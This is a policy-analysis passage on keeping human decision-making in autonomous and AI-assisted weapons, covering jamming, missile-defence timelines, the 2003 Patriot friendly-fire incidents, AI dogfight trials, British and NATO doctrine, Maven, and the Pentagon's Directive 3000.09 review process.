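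In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the U.S. military had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no official statement that it had not. Some weapons could do more than their users allow. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate attacks, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. That rule gives up the advantage this category of weapon was supposed to provide, because the drone cannot attack if the enemy jams the link before the operator approves.

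### Where this leaves the human decision

Work's other categories can keep a person in contact with a machine during a fight. An analyst can reject one of Maven's labels, and a pilot can give a wingman a new task. Weapons in the fifth category have to work after that contact is lost. A person can still make the last decision, but has to make it before the link fails, and the enemy may determine when that happens.

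Deciding early can give a planner several hours to study the target, consult a lawyer and check for civilians nearby, whereas an FPV pilot has seconds and a poor picture. The planner's decision may well be better for a bridge or a warship at anchor, but an early decision becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies and the more the scene can change. In terms of Scharre's three roles, the planner has acted as moral agent in advance, using a forecast, and nobody is left to act as the fail-safe.

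Jamming would also undo much of what Work hoped to gain from the network. In his example of the seven missiles, the commander adjusts the second salvo using what the first reported. If the enemy cuts the link, the report never arrives, and the second salvo flies with the same software as the first. Work expected American personnel to be the country's main advantage, but without the link they can contribute only what they knew before launch.

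The Navy still wants a link to its missiles. According to DOT&E, the next version of LRASM will have communications that reach beyond the horizon, a longer range and a better target library. With the new link, a commander could redirect a missile or call it off long after launch, unless the enemy had jammed the signal.

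## Does the speed of combat force people out of the decision?

Jamming removes people from a decision by cutting their link to the weapon. Speed can remove them even when the link works, because an attack may be over before anyone has understood it. Pentagon officials debated this problem in 2016 as the "Terminator conundrum."

### The Terminator conundrum

In January 2016, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "terminator conundrum". According to the transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he asked what would happen when a machine with artificial intelligence could kill, and how anyone would know in advance what it would do. The moderator replied that a smart sea mine already decides when to explode. Selva answered that engineers write the mine's code and know which signal will set it off, whereas a learning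 weapon might work out the signal for itself. He would allow that, and would let the weapon identify a target, but he said a person had to decide whether to attack.

Selva did not mention a rival in that exchange, but Work did in May. If competitors' "Terminators" turned out to decide faster, he asked, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Scharre quotes the remark in *Ground Robotics*, a set of briefing slides. By August, Selva was also asking who would want to cross the line first. The conundrum had become whether the United States should copy a rival that fields weapons that kill without a human decision and gains an advantage from their speed.

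Work said autonomous weapons would tempt authoritarian governments because they would let leaders keep the power to act among a handful of people. He was speaking at a Washington Post event covered in the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. His prediction fits the early history poorly. According to Scharre (2017), in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, more than 30 countries had defences that could engage incoming threats automatically under supervision. Israel made the Harpy, which hunts radars without further permission, and its buyers included India and South Korea as well as China.

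Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, doubted that Work's human-machine teams would stay ahead. In Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), he described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a person to fire. Kendall said that automating the last step "would take nothing" and that less careful rivals would do it. He accepted that, for the time being, people with machines might make better decisions than machines alone, but he did not know how long that would last. A Pentagon spokesman later stressed that Kendall had not proposed changing American policy.

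Selva gave his own answer to the Senate in July 2017, when Senator Gary Peters asked about Russian plans for AI-directed weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017) records him predicting a "raucous debate" in the department over removing people from lethal decisions. He did not think it reasonable "to put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life", because American forces take their values to war and the laws of war require attacks to be discriminate and proportionate. But he also wanted the military to study such weapons so that it could find and exploit their vulnerabilities.

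A force could jam the sensors of a rival's autonomous weapon or feed it decoys instead of building a faster one. This works only if the weapon has a weakness that the defender can find in time, and Selva could not promise that.

### How much time does a person have?

Suppose a warship detects a low-flying missile 30 kilometres away. The missile arrives in about 100 seconds at Mach 0.9, but in 15 seconds at Mach 6, or about two kilometres a second.

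The officer has less time than that, because an interceptor must fly out to meet the missile. If *R* is the distance at detection, *D* the shortest safe distance for an interception, *v* the missile's speed and *u* the interceptor's, then

time to decide = (*R* − *D*) ÷ *v* − *D* ÷ *u*.

If the interceptor averages one kilometre a second and the safe distance is five kilometres, the officer has 7.5 seconds against the Mach 6 missile and about 77 seconds against the slower one.

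The American destroyer Carney engaged weapons fired by Yemen's Houthi movement 51 times between October 2023 and May 2024. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, according to Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024). The crew had to determine whether the missile was inbound, whether it was within reach, and whether any sailors were out on deck, where a launch could hurt them, according to Task & Purpose. Even nine seconds would have been too slow for the Mach 6 example.

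| Human task | Mach 6: 7.5 seconds | Mach 0.9: 77 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a launch the system has already begun to prepare | Perhaps, if the officer is watching | Yes |
| Check the missile's course and range, then approve | Unlikely | Yes |
| Try to identify an unknown aircraft by radio | No | Perhaps once |
| Fire, see whether the interceptor missed, and fire again | No | Yes |
| Ask a higher headquarters | No | Only if someone is already on the line |

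Even if a machine fired instantly, its first interceptor would meet the Mach 6 missile after ten seconds, too late to launch another if it missed, so the ship would have to fire two at the start. Against the slower missile, an officer could think for 20 seconds and still have time for a second attempt.

The number of missiles matters as much as speed does. Seventy-seven seconds is comfortable for one missile, but divided among the 60 in Work's example, it would be 1.3 seconds each.

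Better sensors can restore some of the lost time. If an aircraft's radar detected the Mach 6 missile at 60 kilometres instead of 30, the officer would have 22.5 seconds, three times as long. A navy can therefore spend money to keep a person in the decision, up to a point. Once an attack is too fast or too large, the person has to make the useful decisions earlier: when to turn on the automatic mode, which directions it covers, and what it must leave alone.

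### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the operators of a Patriot air-defence battery had a minute to decide whether to fire, and still shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the Patriot's radar. The following week a Patriot missile struck a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to SpaceNews.

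Patriot did much better against missiles, its main targets. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the system appeared to have shot down nine. Including the two friendly aircraft, that makes 11 engagements, and two out of 11 is the 18 percent friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

Several failures combined:

- The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have sent coded signals to friendly batteries, had stopped working. A power failure also disabled the warning light, so the crew did not know. They began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet about a minute's flight from the battery, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.
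- Patriot wrongly classified both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as enemy missiles, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts.
- Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. This came from an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

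The Defense Science Board (2005) added that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over a region with about 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone.

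The automation was designed for targets that leave almost no time to respond, but the Army used it among many slower aircraft. A minute was long enough for an operator to question the Tornado's label, but the time was little help if the screen showed a missile and there was no other evidence. Automation bias may have made matters worse, though even an unbiased operator would have struggled with the same display.

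The British began fitting new identification equipment to all their Tornados, and the US Army reportedly sped up work on a system for tracking friendly forces. The Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Board also found the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Better identification is probably the most important of these measures, because requiring an operator to approve every shot adds little protection unless the operator has information that the machine lacks or has misread.

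### When competition sets the pace

In missile defence, the laws of physics limit how long people have to decide. Cyberattacks and jamming impose a similar limit because they can succeed in a fraction of a second. Approving targets and planning operations have no such natural deadline, but staff hurry because they think the enemy will act first.

The usual argument for speed comes from John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Whoever completes the cycle faster can act before the opponent has adjusted. Work adopted the idea. *Restoring the Asymmetry*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his prediction that AI would permanently change the human OODA loop. According to another account in the magazine, he expected automation to let militaries operate much faster at every level, from strategy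 to tactics, and thought this would be the key to victory.

Speed helps when a target is about to move. Suppose a mobile launcher stays in place for 20 minutes after firing. Sensors take five minutes to find it and a missile takes ten to reach it, which leaves staff five minutes to approve the attack. If they take eight, the launcher escapes. Approval within four minutes is fast enough to hit it, and approval within four seconds would gain nothing more.

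The enemy can respond by moving the launcher after 15 minutes, which leaves no time for approval and will tempt the attacker to automate it. Removing the person may be the easiest way to save time, but it is rarely the only one. The attacker could also find the launcher sooner or station missiles closer to it. Cutting the missile's flight from ten minutes to five would restore the staff's five minutes for approval.

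Speed is worth less when the decision is poor. A fast machine that attacks decoys wastes its missiles and may reveal where they came from. Maven sped up targeting in the war with Iran, but that did not prevent the attack on the Minab school. Work's worry about fast, bad decisions is most realistic where delay is fatal and mistakes do little harm, as in a duel between jammers. It is less realistic in campaign planning, where one mistake can do more harm than several hours of delay.

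Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that the pursuit of speed became an unquestioned orthodoxy. Boyd could assume that the pilot making the decision was loyal, but a hacker who takes over a network of machines may turn all of them against their own side at once, whereas a traitor among human soldiers does local damage. The article accepts automation where speed is critical, but would otherwise keep people in the decision and train them to fight without computers.

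The setting also matters. Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but he opposes them in close ground combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in which intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos believes that AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that it cannot judge intent as a soldier can. His story supports the first belief better than the second, since the human judgment failed. It also suggests that a program that checks evidence quickly could give an officer more time to think while leaving the officer in charge.

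### Machines in a dogfight

Close-range air combat is the best-known test of whether machines can win by being faster. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset and won 5–0.

Heron's program had an important advantage because the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position and movement, which a real aircraft would have to work out from imperfect sensors. The pilot, by contrast, had to keep the enemy in view through a headset. The fights involved only guns, and the program took head-on shots that Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. The result showed that a machine could outfly a skilled person in a simplified contest, but the contest did not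 test how well the machine would identify an enemy.

DARPA and the Air Force next put AI programs in the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. The programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 600 metres of it. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. The project team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights. Officials did not say which side won, so the tests are evidence that AI could fly such fights safely but don't show whether it was better at them than a human pilot.

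Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024. He told the Associated Press that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said that people would oversee their use.

DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, moved on to groups of aircraft that fight with missiles beyond visual range. In mid-2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent built by the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range, including one against another real Gripen. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire. The uncrewed FQ-42A's missile launch in December 2026 brought the Air Force closer to fighting this way without a pilot aboard.

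A machine can fly and aim much faster than a person without choosing whom to kill. In a gunfight, an enemy aircraft may be in the sights for less than a second, so a pilot who had to approve each burst would often miss. But the pilot can identify the aircraft beforehand, authorise an attack on it, and leave the timing to the machine. Speed is a stronger reason to automate the choice of target when many unidentified aircraft arrive at once.

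### Could automated forces escalate on their own?

If both sides automate to keep up with each other, the interaction between their machines may create a new danger. A machine on one side could misread a manoeuvre and fire, a machine on the other could return fire, and others could join in. By the time leaders learn of the first shot, they may already have to explain a battle or decide whether to retaliate for it.

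Scharre (2018) compares this risk to sudden crashes in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a steep fall in American share prices, which recovered most of the loss within the hour. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses in trading individual shares, but no regulator can pause two hostile militaries. Scharre also warns that a fault in one machine may recur in every copy, whereas a nervous officer endangers only what that officer controls.

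In April 2016, Russian aircraft flew fast and extremely low past the American destroyer Donald Cook. The crew took the flights as a provocation and held fire, but an automatic defence set to engage anything low, fast and close might have shot the aircraft down. An accident might also have led to a clash. Work asked in Brussels that month whether the Russians would have believed that the ship had not fired if one of the aircraft had crashed.

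The comparison with markets is weaker for physical weapons. Programs can trade thousands of times a second, but missiles take seconds or minutes to arrive, and ships run out of them. Leaders would often have time to stop a second or third exchange, if not the first. A runaway exchange is easier to imagine in cyberspace, where attacks are easy to repeat. No war has yet started this way, so the argument rests on analogy and on near misses involving human decision-makers.

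General David Perkins, who led the Army's training command in 2016, responded to Kendall's warning by saying that autonomy was not entirely new, since nobody can recall an artillery shell if a school bus drives into its path. Commanders therefore study where civilians are likely to be and set rules before they fire. Such rules resemble a computer's if-then instructions, so people could write them for machines too, according to Breaking Defense.

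Rules of this kind could prevent some escalation. A ship's defences might have permission to destroy an incoming missile but not to attack the aircraft or base that launched it. Destroying the missile protects the crew and usually kills nobody. Kendall's tank would cross that boundary if it fired automatically, because it would shoot at people. But rules written in advance cover only the situations that the people who wrote them imagined, and those people do not know what rules the other side's machines follow.

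Limiting the scope of automatic fire would contain the damage when the rules fail. A commander could turn it on for ten minutes, in one direction, with eight interceptors, after which a person would have to renew the permission. Like a halt in stock trading, this would force a pause, but only on one side. An enemy who guessed the limit could send eight cheap drones to use up the interceptors, then follow them with a missile. Tight limits therefore suit a tense peace better than a battle already under way.

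Mutual restraint would address the competition directly. In August 2016 Selva called for a debate about limits, because without them nobody could tell whether a country was moving towards a violation. He also said, in European Security's *DoD Studies ‘Terminator’ Weapons Conundrum, Selva Says*, that the United States had to be ready for others to break any convention. Compliance would be hard to check. The Center for Public Integrity points out that weapons designed to wait for human approval would need only minor modifications to act without it, and an inspector might not see the difference.

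Another reason for doubt is historical. Peter Singer, a specialist on future war quoted in New America's *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016), suggested submarine warfare as a parallel. Germany's unrestricted submarine attacks helped bring the United States into the First World War, and Washington later signed treaties against the practice. But within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

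Rivals might find it easier to agree on how their machines behave near each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and aircraft at sea. It did not limit the weapons either side could carry. A similar agreement could require uncrewed aircraft to keep a set distance from foreign warships, and a ship's crew could see on radar whether an aircraft had come too close.

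## What did Britain and other NATO allies adopt?

In May 2018 Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) published its own case for human-machine teaming in Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*. The note argues that the forces with the most effective teams of people and machines will have the advantage in war, even over forces with newer or more expensive algorithms.

Much of the note's argument came from America. It quotes Scharre before its preface, draws on American lessons from automated air defence, and recounts the 2005 freestyle tournament in Kasparov's words. The chess evidence was already out of date, because an engine had beaten the best teams in 2017. A footnote reports that AlphaZero had taught itself top-level chess in four hours, but the MOD did not connect this to the tournament.

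The MOD went further than Work in expecting machines to replace some crewed weapons. It described three overlapping phases in which machines first augment existing forces, then work in parallel with them, and finally supersede some of them. Heavy armour, for instance, could be superseded because swarms of cheap drones can destroy the fuel tankers it depends on. The MOD's precedent was naval aviation. Aircraft only scouted for battleships in 1914, but aircraft carriers dominated war at sea by 1941, even though navies had spent most of their money on battleships. This precedent shows how a cheap weapon can displace an expensive one, but it doesn't show that machines can replace people, because the aircraft still had pilots.

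The note bases the best mix of people and machines on how easily each task can be reduced to clear rules and measures. By that test, accounting is easier to automate than waiting at tables. Infantry fighting in a city would be among the last military tasks to be automated, because a soldier must open doors, climb over debris and judge whether someone holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. The MOD also warned against automating everything possible and leaving people the rest, much as Licklider had criticised "semi-automatic" systems in 1960.

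The note's main proposal was variable autonomy, in which operators change how much a machine does by itself as the risk changes. In trials in 2016 by the MOD's research laboratory and the company Qinetiq, operators could cope with four or five systems at once if none needed concentrated attention. In the note's example, one person can watch video from four circling drones, but would ignore three of them while flying the fourth through difficult terrain under threat. The note reports no error rates, though the result is consistent with the fan-out estimates for wingmen.

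The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* explains that concept notes look "beyond current policy and financial horizons" and aim to influence later decisions. They are neither policy nor doctrine, so nobody had to follow or fund this one. The note assumed that AI would remain narrow, and warned that its conclusions would no longer hold once machines approached general human ability. That caveat matters more now that general-purpose language models are used for staff work in targeting systems.

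### Augmenting people

In 2021 the centre that wrote the note published a study of human augmentation with the German armed forces' planning office. The British and German planners treated assistance and enhancement, which Work had separated, as one field ranging from wearable devices and exoskeletons to drugs, brain interfaces and gene editing. They thought that augmentation would bind people and machines together.

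In their 2021 study *Human Augmentation*, Britain and Germany were more willing than Robert Work to consider altering soldiers' bodies. But the study was exploratory and did not commit either country to giving soldiers implants or changing their genes.

### From a concept to rules

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) issued binding rules on AI in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The rules cover everything from weapons to personnel software. They require "meaningful human control", which the MOD expects to achieve through "context-appropriate human involvement".

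JSP 936 does not list forbidden systems. The MOD judges how a system works instead of what it does, and thinks developers could make most ideas acceptable. The level of ethical risk determines who must approve a project. The organisation responsible can usually approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers.

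Developers must also analyse which functions to give to people and which to AI, as Fitts's group did for air traffic control, and ensure that people remain accountable for the results. When AI advises an operator, developers should identify what other information the operator has, which is a useful check against the kind of failure reported at Minab. But "should" in JSP 936 means recommended practice, so this step is not compulsory, as a "must" would be.

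The MOD's cover note describes the rules as an "aiming point" because many of the tools for meeting them were still in development. Projects may also trade ethical risks against military needs if a designated senior officer makes sure that someone manages those risks. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says every major MOD organisation has now appointed such an officer, but the appointments alone don't show whether these officers have changed or stopped any projects. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says Britain still buys AI through a process designed for hardware, even though a model that passed its tests can fail six months into operational use.

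### An army that is one-fifth crewed

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 applied teaming to the whole British Army. European Security & Defence's *The SDR and the British Army* (2025) quotes its "20-40-40" mix. Crewed platforms would make up 20 percent and control another 40 percent that is reusable, such as drones that survive repeated missions. The last 40 percent would be "consumables", including shells, missiles and one-way attack drones.

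These percentages are hard to interpret. They can't be a simple count, because an army needs far more shells than tanks. Forces News' *Inside the British Army's 20-40-40 plan to boost battlefield lethality* treats the crewed 20 percent as a share of combat capability, which is difficult to measure. *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation* (Fiorenza, 2025) reports that General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, wanted to spend half the money on the crewed fifth and half on the rest. If the shares do measure capability, a unit of capability from crewed equipment would cost four times as much as one from the rest.

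The government also promised to make the Army ten times more lethal. RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* questions what that means. Walker already planned to double the Army's combat power by 2027 and again by 2030, but that would only quadruple it. RUSI also points out that the review gave no force mix for the Royal Air Force (RAF).

Some equipment has arrived. In May 2025 the RAF introduced StormShroud, a drone that jams enemy radar to protect crewed fighters, and ordered an initial 24. The Army tested a targeting network called Asgard in Estonia the same month, and the MOD said it had cut decision times from hours to minutes. As with Maven, faster decisions are not evidence that the targets were right. A year after the review, its co-author General Sir Richard Barrons said the Army had "a great narrative", but Forces News' *Strategic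 Defence Review hailed as transformative* reported problems. Without an agreed measure, nobody outside the Army can tell how close it is to the planned mix.

### Allied wingmen

According to UK Defence Journal's *British forces to adopt hybrid high-low force mix*, the review expected a crewed aircraft to remain at the centre of British air combat only until AI and autonomy were capable and trusted enough. Like Licklider, it treated the partnership between people and machines as possibly temporary.

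Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a crewed fighter for 2035 under the Global Combat Air Programme. France, Germany and Spain planned a similar combination of a fighter, drones and a shared network in their Future Combat Air System, but by the end of 2025 a dispute between the manufacturers Dassault and Airbus had delayed the project's next phase. Britain cancelled Mosquito, its own experimental wingman, in 2022 before it flew.

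Turkey moved faster with its own aircraft. In November 2025, the manufacturer Baykar announced that its uncrewed jet, Kızılelma, had shot down a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile.

Australia, a close partner outside NATO, fired an air-to-air missile from its Ghost Bat drone in December 2025, about a year before the American FQ-42A did. A crewed fighter shared targeting data, and the crew of a radar aircraft authorised the shot. Boeing's Australian subsidiary had first flown the Ghost Bat in February 2021, more than four years before the first flights of the American prototypes.

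Allied projects for uncrewed wingmen therefore mostly developed in parallel with American ones. Several countries wanted more aircraft than they could afford to crew, and they began similar projects without waiting to buy an American design.

### NATO buys Maven

NATO's clearest direct borrowing is Maven Smart System. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced that NATO had finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. Janes (2025) reported that the purchase took only six months and that, according to a NATO representative, nine member states were already using Maven.

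NATO's Maven Smart System became fully operational on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that NATO deployed more than 50 applications on it during 2025. The platform is still Palantir's, but NATO has some independence from the United States because it keeps the data on its own servers and can use models from France's Mistral AI as well as America's Meta. "Fully operational" means that Maven met the command's requirements and that NATO may use it on classified networks for exercises and missions, but the status is not evidence that officers make better decisions with it.

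### Three formulas and one strike

Allies can use the same software under different rules. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. "Judgment and care" repeats the wording of the AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Britain uses its own phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement".

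The Cove, an Australian Army website, published a scenario that shows how the formulas could conflict. At 2.47 a.m. an ally's AI recommends a strike with 0.94 confidence. The ally's intelligence staff have studied the target for 16 hours, but the commander has never met them. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

Suppose the commander is British and the MOD has assessed the software only for planned strikes, for which staff have hours to check the evidence.

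| Formula | The main test in this case | May the strike go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| American | Can the commander exercise appropriate judgment over the weapon? | Probably, because a person chooses the target |
| NATO | Has someone taken care and clear responsibility? | Probably, if the commander accepts responsibility |
| British | Has the MOD assessed human control for this use of the software? | Not until it has done so |

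Britain's JSP 936 is stricter because it covers decision aids as well as weapons. It requires foreign AI to meet British policy. If forces change how they use a system, it also requires a new review of how people control that system.

But the three formulas can lead to the same answer. If the MOD had already assessed the software for urgent strikes, it could count the ally's 16 hours of analysis as human involvement. An American commander could also decide that 90 seconds was too short for appropriate judgment. All three formulas depend on the word "appropriate", and none requires a person to approve every shot.

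The Cove notes that Australia has not chosen among these standards. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) preserves individual accountability, but The Cove argues that it does not specify what standard a commander must meet in those 90 seconds. The Cove says that in practice, Australians working with allies follow whatever standard the ally has built into the tool.

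### Differences in wording and in law

Some apparent differences come only from definitions. In 2018 the MOD said it had no lethal autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any, but accepted that Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, was "very highly automated". Under the American definition, Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon when it fires by itself while its crew supervises. Britain avoided that label by defining an autonomous system as one that understood "higher-level intent", which would exclude almost any weapon of the time.

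Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), from a British campaign group, welcomed signs in the concept note that the MOD might be more flexible. JSP 936 now describes an autonomous system as one that can act on high-level goals, which is a lower standard. The UK Government still tells the United Nations that it has no fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A missile defence system that fires by itself can fall outside that definition if people have set suitable limits and remain responsible for it.

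Allies disagree more seriously about international law. In September 2025, 42 states called for formal negotiations on autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that 14 of those states were NATO members. Britain did not join, although its rules require meaningful human control and it had repeatedly called the convention the right place to discuss the subject.

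By early 2026 the draft text referred to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combined British and American terms. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the text no longer required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

In November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, according to *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the instrument has no settled legal status.

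## What did Pentagon rules require of the human?

Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every engagement. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, three years before Work told the chess story at the Reagan Forum. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that news reports have often wrongly described the directive as a ban.

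### The standard of judgment

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". A second rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. Neither rule specifies when a person must decide or how much that person must know about the target.

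American officials left the word "appropriate" open on purpose. In an August 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that the right level of judgment could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon. Judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not include controlling it in flight. A commander who studies a stretch of desert for signs of civilians, limits a weapon to half an hour there and launches it may meet the standard, even though the weapon selects the vehicle it hits. An officer who approves 60 shots in a minute may exercise less judgment than that commander, despite being in the loop for every shot.

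The Department of Defense is more specific about controls, requiring that trained operators be able to see which actions they perform and which the system performs, what state the system is in, and how to switch its functions on and off. This would have only partly helped the Patriot crews of 2003, because a clear display can still label a friendly aircraft as a missile.

The directive excludes some systems, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and anything that is not a weapon system. It would not cover the smart sea mine that Selva's moderator raised in 2016. As usually read, it would also not cover Maven, which recommends targets but does not attack them.

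### Testing and senior review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers must go through realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for behaviour nobody anticipated. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. If the software changes after the first operational tests, they must test it again to make sure the safety features still work.

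The directive is meant to reduce unintended engagements, including attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Testing a weapon does little to prevent attacks based on bad information. A cruise missile can pass the kind of test the directive describes and still hit a mislabelled school, because it flies precisely to the coordinates it is given.

Three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

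In large programmes, the first of those stages, formal development, begins only at the milestone where full engineering starts, so earlier research can go ahead without the review. The second, fielding, means making a weapon available for operations, and excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or saturation attacks
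- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which would include some forms of jamming

The two defensive exemptions and the one for non-lethal force apply only to materiel targets (equipment). Together with the exclusion of cyber weapons, the list closely matches the exceptions Work gave at Brookings, so his centaur model and the directive allowed machines to act on their own in much the same cases. They differed on offensive weapons, for which Work promised a human decision and the directive provided an approval procedure.

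### A wingman and a loitering weapon

Suppose an uncrewed wingman finds enemy aircraft, shows them to a pilot, follows the one the pilot picks and fires only on the pilot's command. The directive applies because the wingman is armed. The wingman counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses what to attack, so it leaves the directive's flow chart at the first question and goes through the ordinary process for buying weapons. The programme has to document why the wingman needs no senior review, and the wingman still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review.

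Adding a mode that let the wingman choose its own targets after losing contact with the pilot would bring it under senior review, even if commanders expected to use that mode rarely.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for bases and crewed platforms, which covers only sudden or saturation attacks. It would let the wingman shoot down incoming missiles by itself without a senior review, as long as an operator could stop it. The exemption applies to "materiel" targets, but the directive leaves the meaning of that term to a separate Pentagon dictionary. If a crewed enemy fighter counts as materiel, a wingman that waits for the pilot's order before every offensive shot could attack that fighter on its own in self-defence.

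A hypothetical loitering weapon searches a 20-kilometre square for 40 minutes and dives on any mobile missile launcher it recognises. It is autonomous because it picks its own targets. No exemption applies, because it does not defend anything and its force is lethal. It therefore needs the full review, which requires plans the first time and mostly evidence the second.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
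|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Tests, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish within set limits, stop, or ask an operator | Covered by the general testing rules |
| People and objects nearby | The design and the plan for using it account for the risk | Operators can use it with appropriate care and within the law |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials | Trials have assessed it, and engineers can correct it quickly |
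| Law | A preliminary legal review | A full legal review |

None of these checks covers whether a person will approve the attack on each launcher. People make their decisions earlier, when a commander sets the square, the 40 minutes and the type of target, and when the reviewers judge that those limits are enough. The reviewers might well approve the weapon for an empty desert but refuse it for a city.

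An approval covers only the uses the officials considered. If the Army later wanted the weapon to hunt trucks instead of launchers, or to search a town, it would need a new review, provided the change was substantial. The directive does not define "substantially", which could matter a great deal for software that engineers revise every few weeks. Regional commanders may not decide on their own authority to use a weapon autonomously if it was approved for semi-autonomous use, unless the autonomous use is exempt.

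The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials involved. The general rules on testing and on designing for human judgment still apply. Under a law for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver.

### The 2023 revision and the missing numbers

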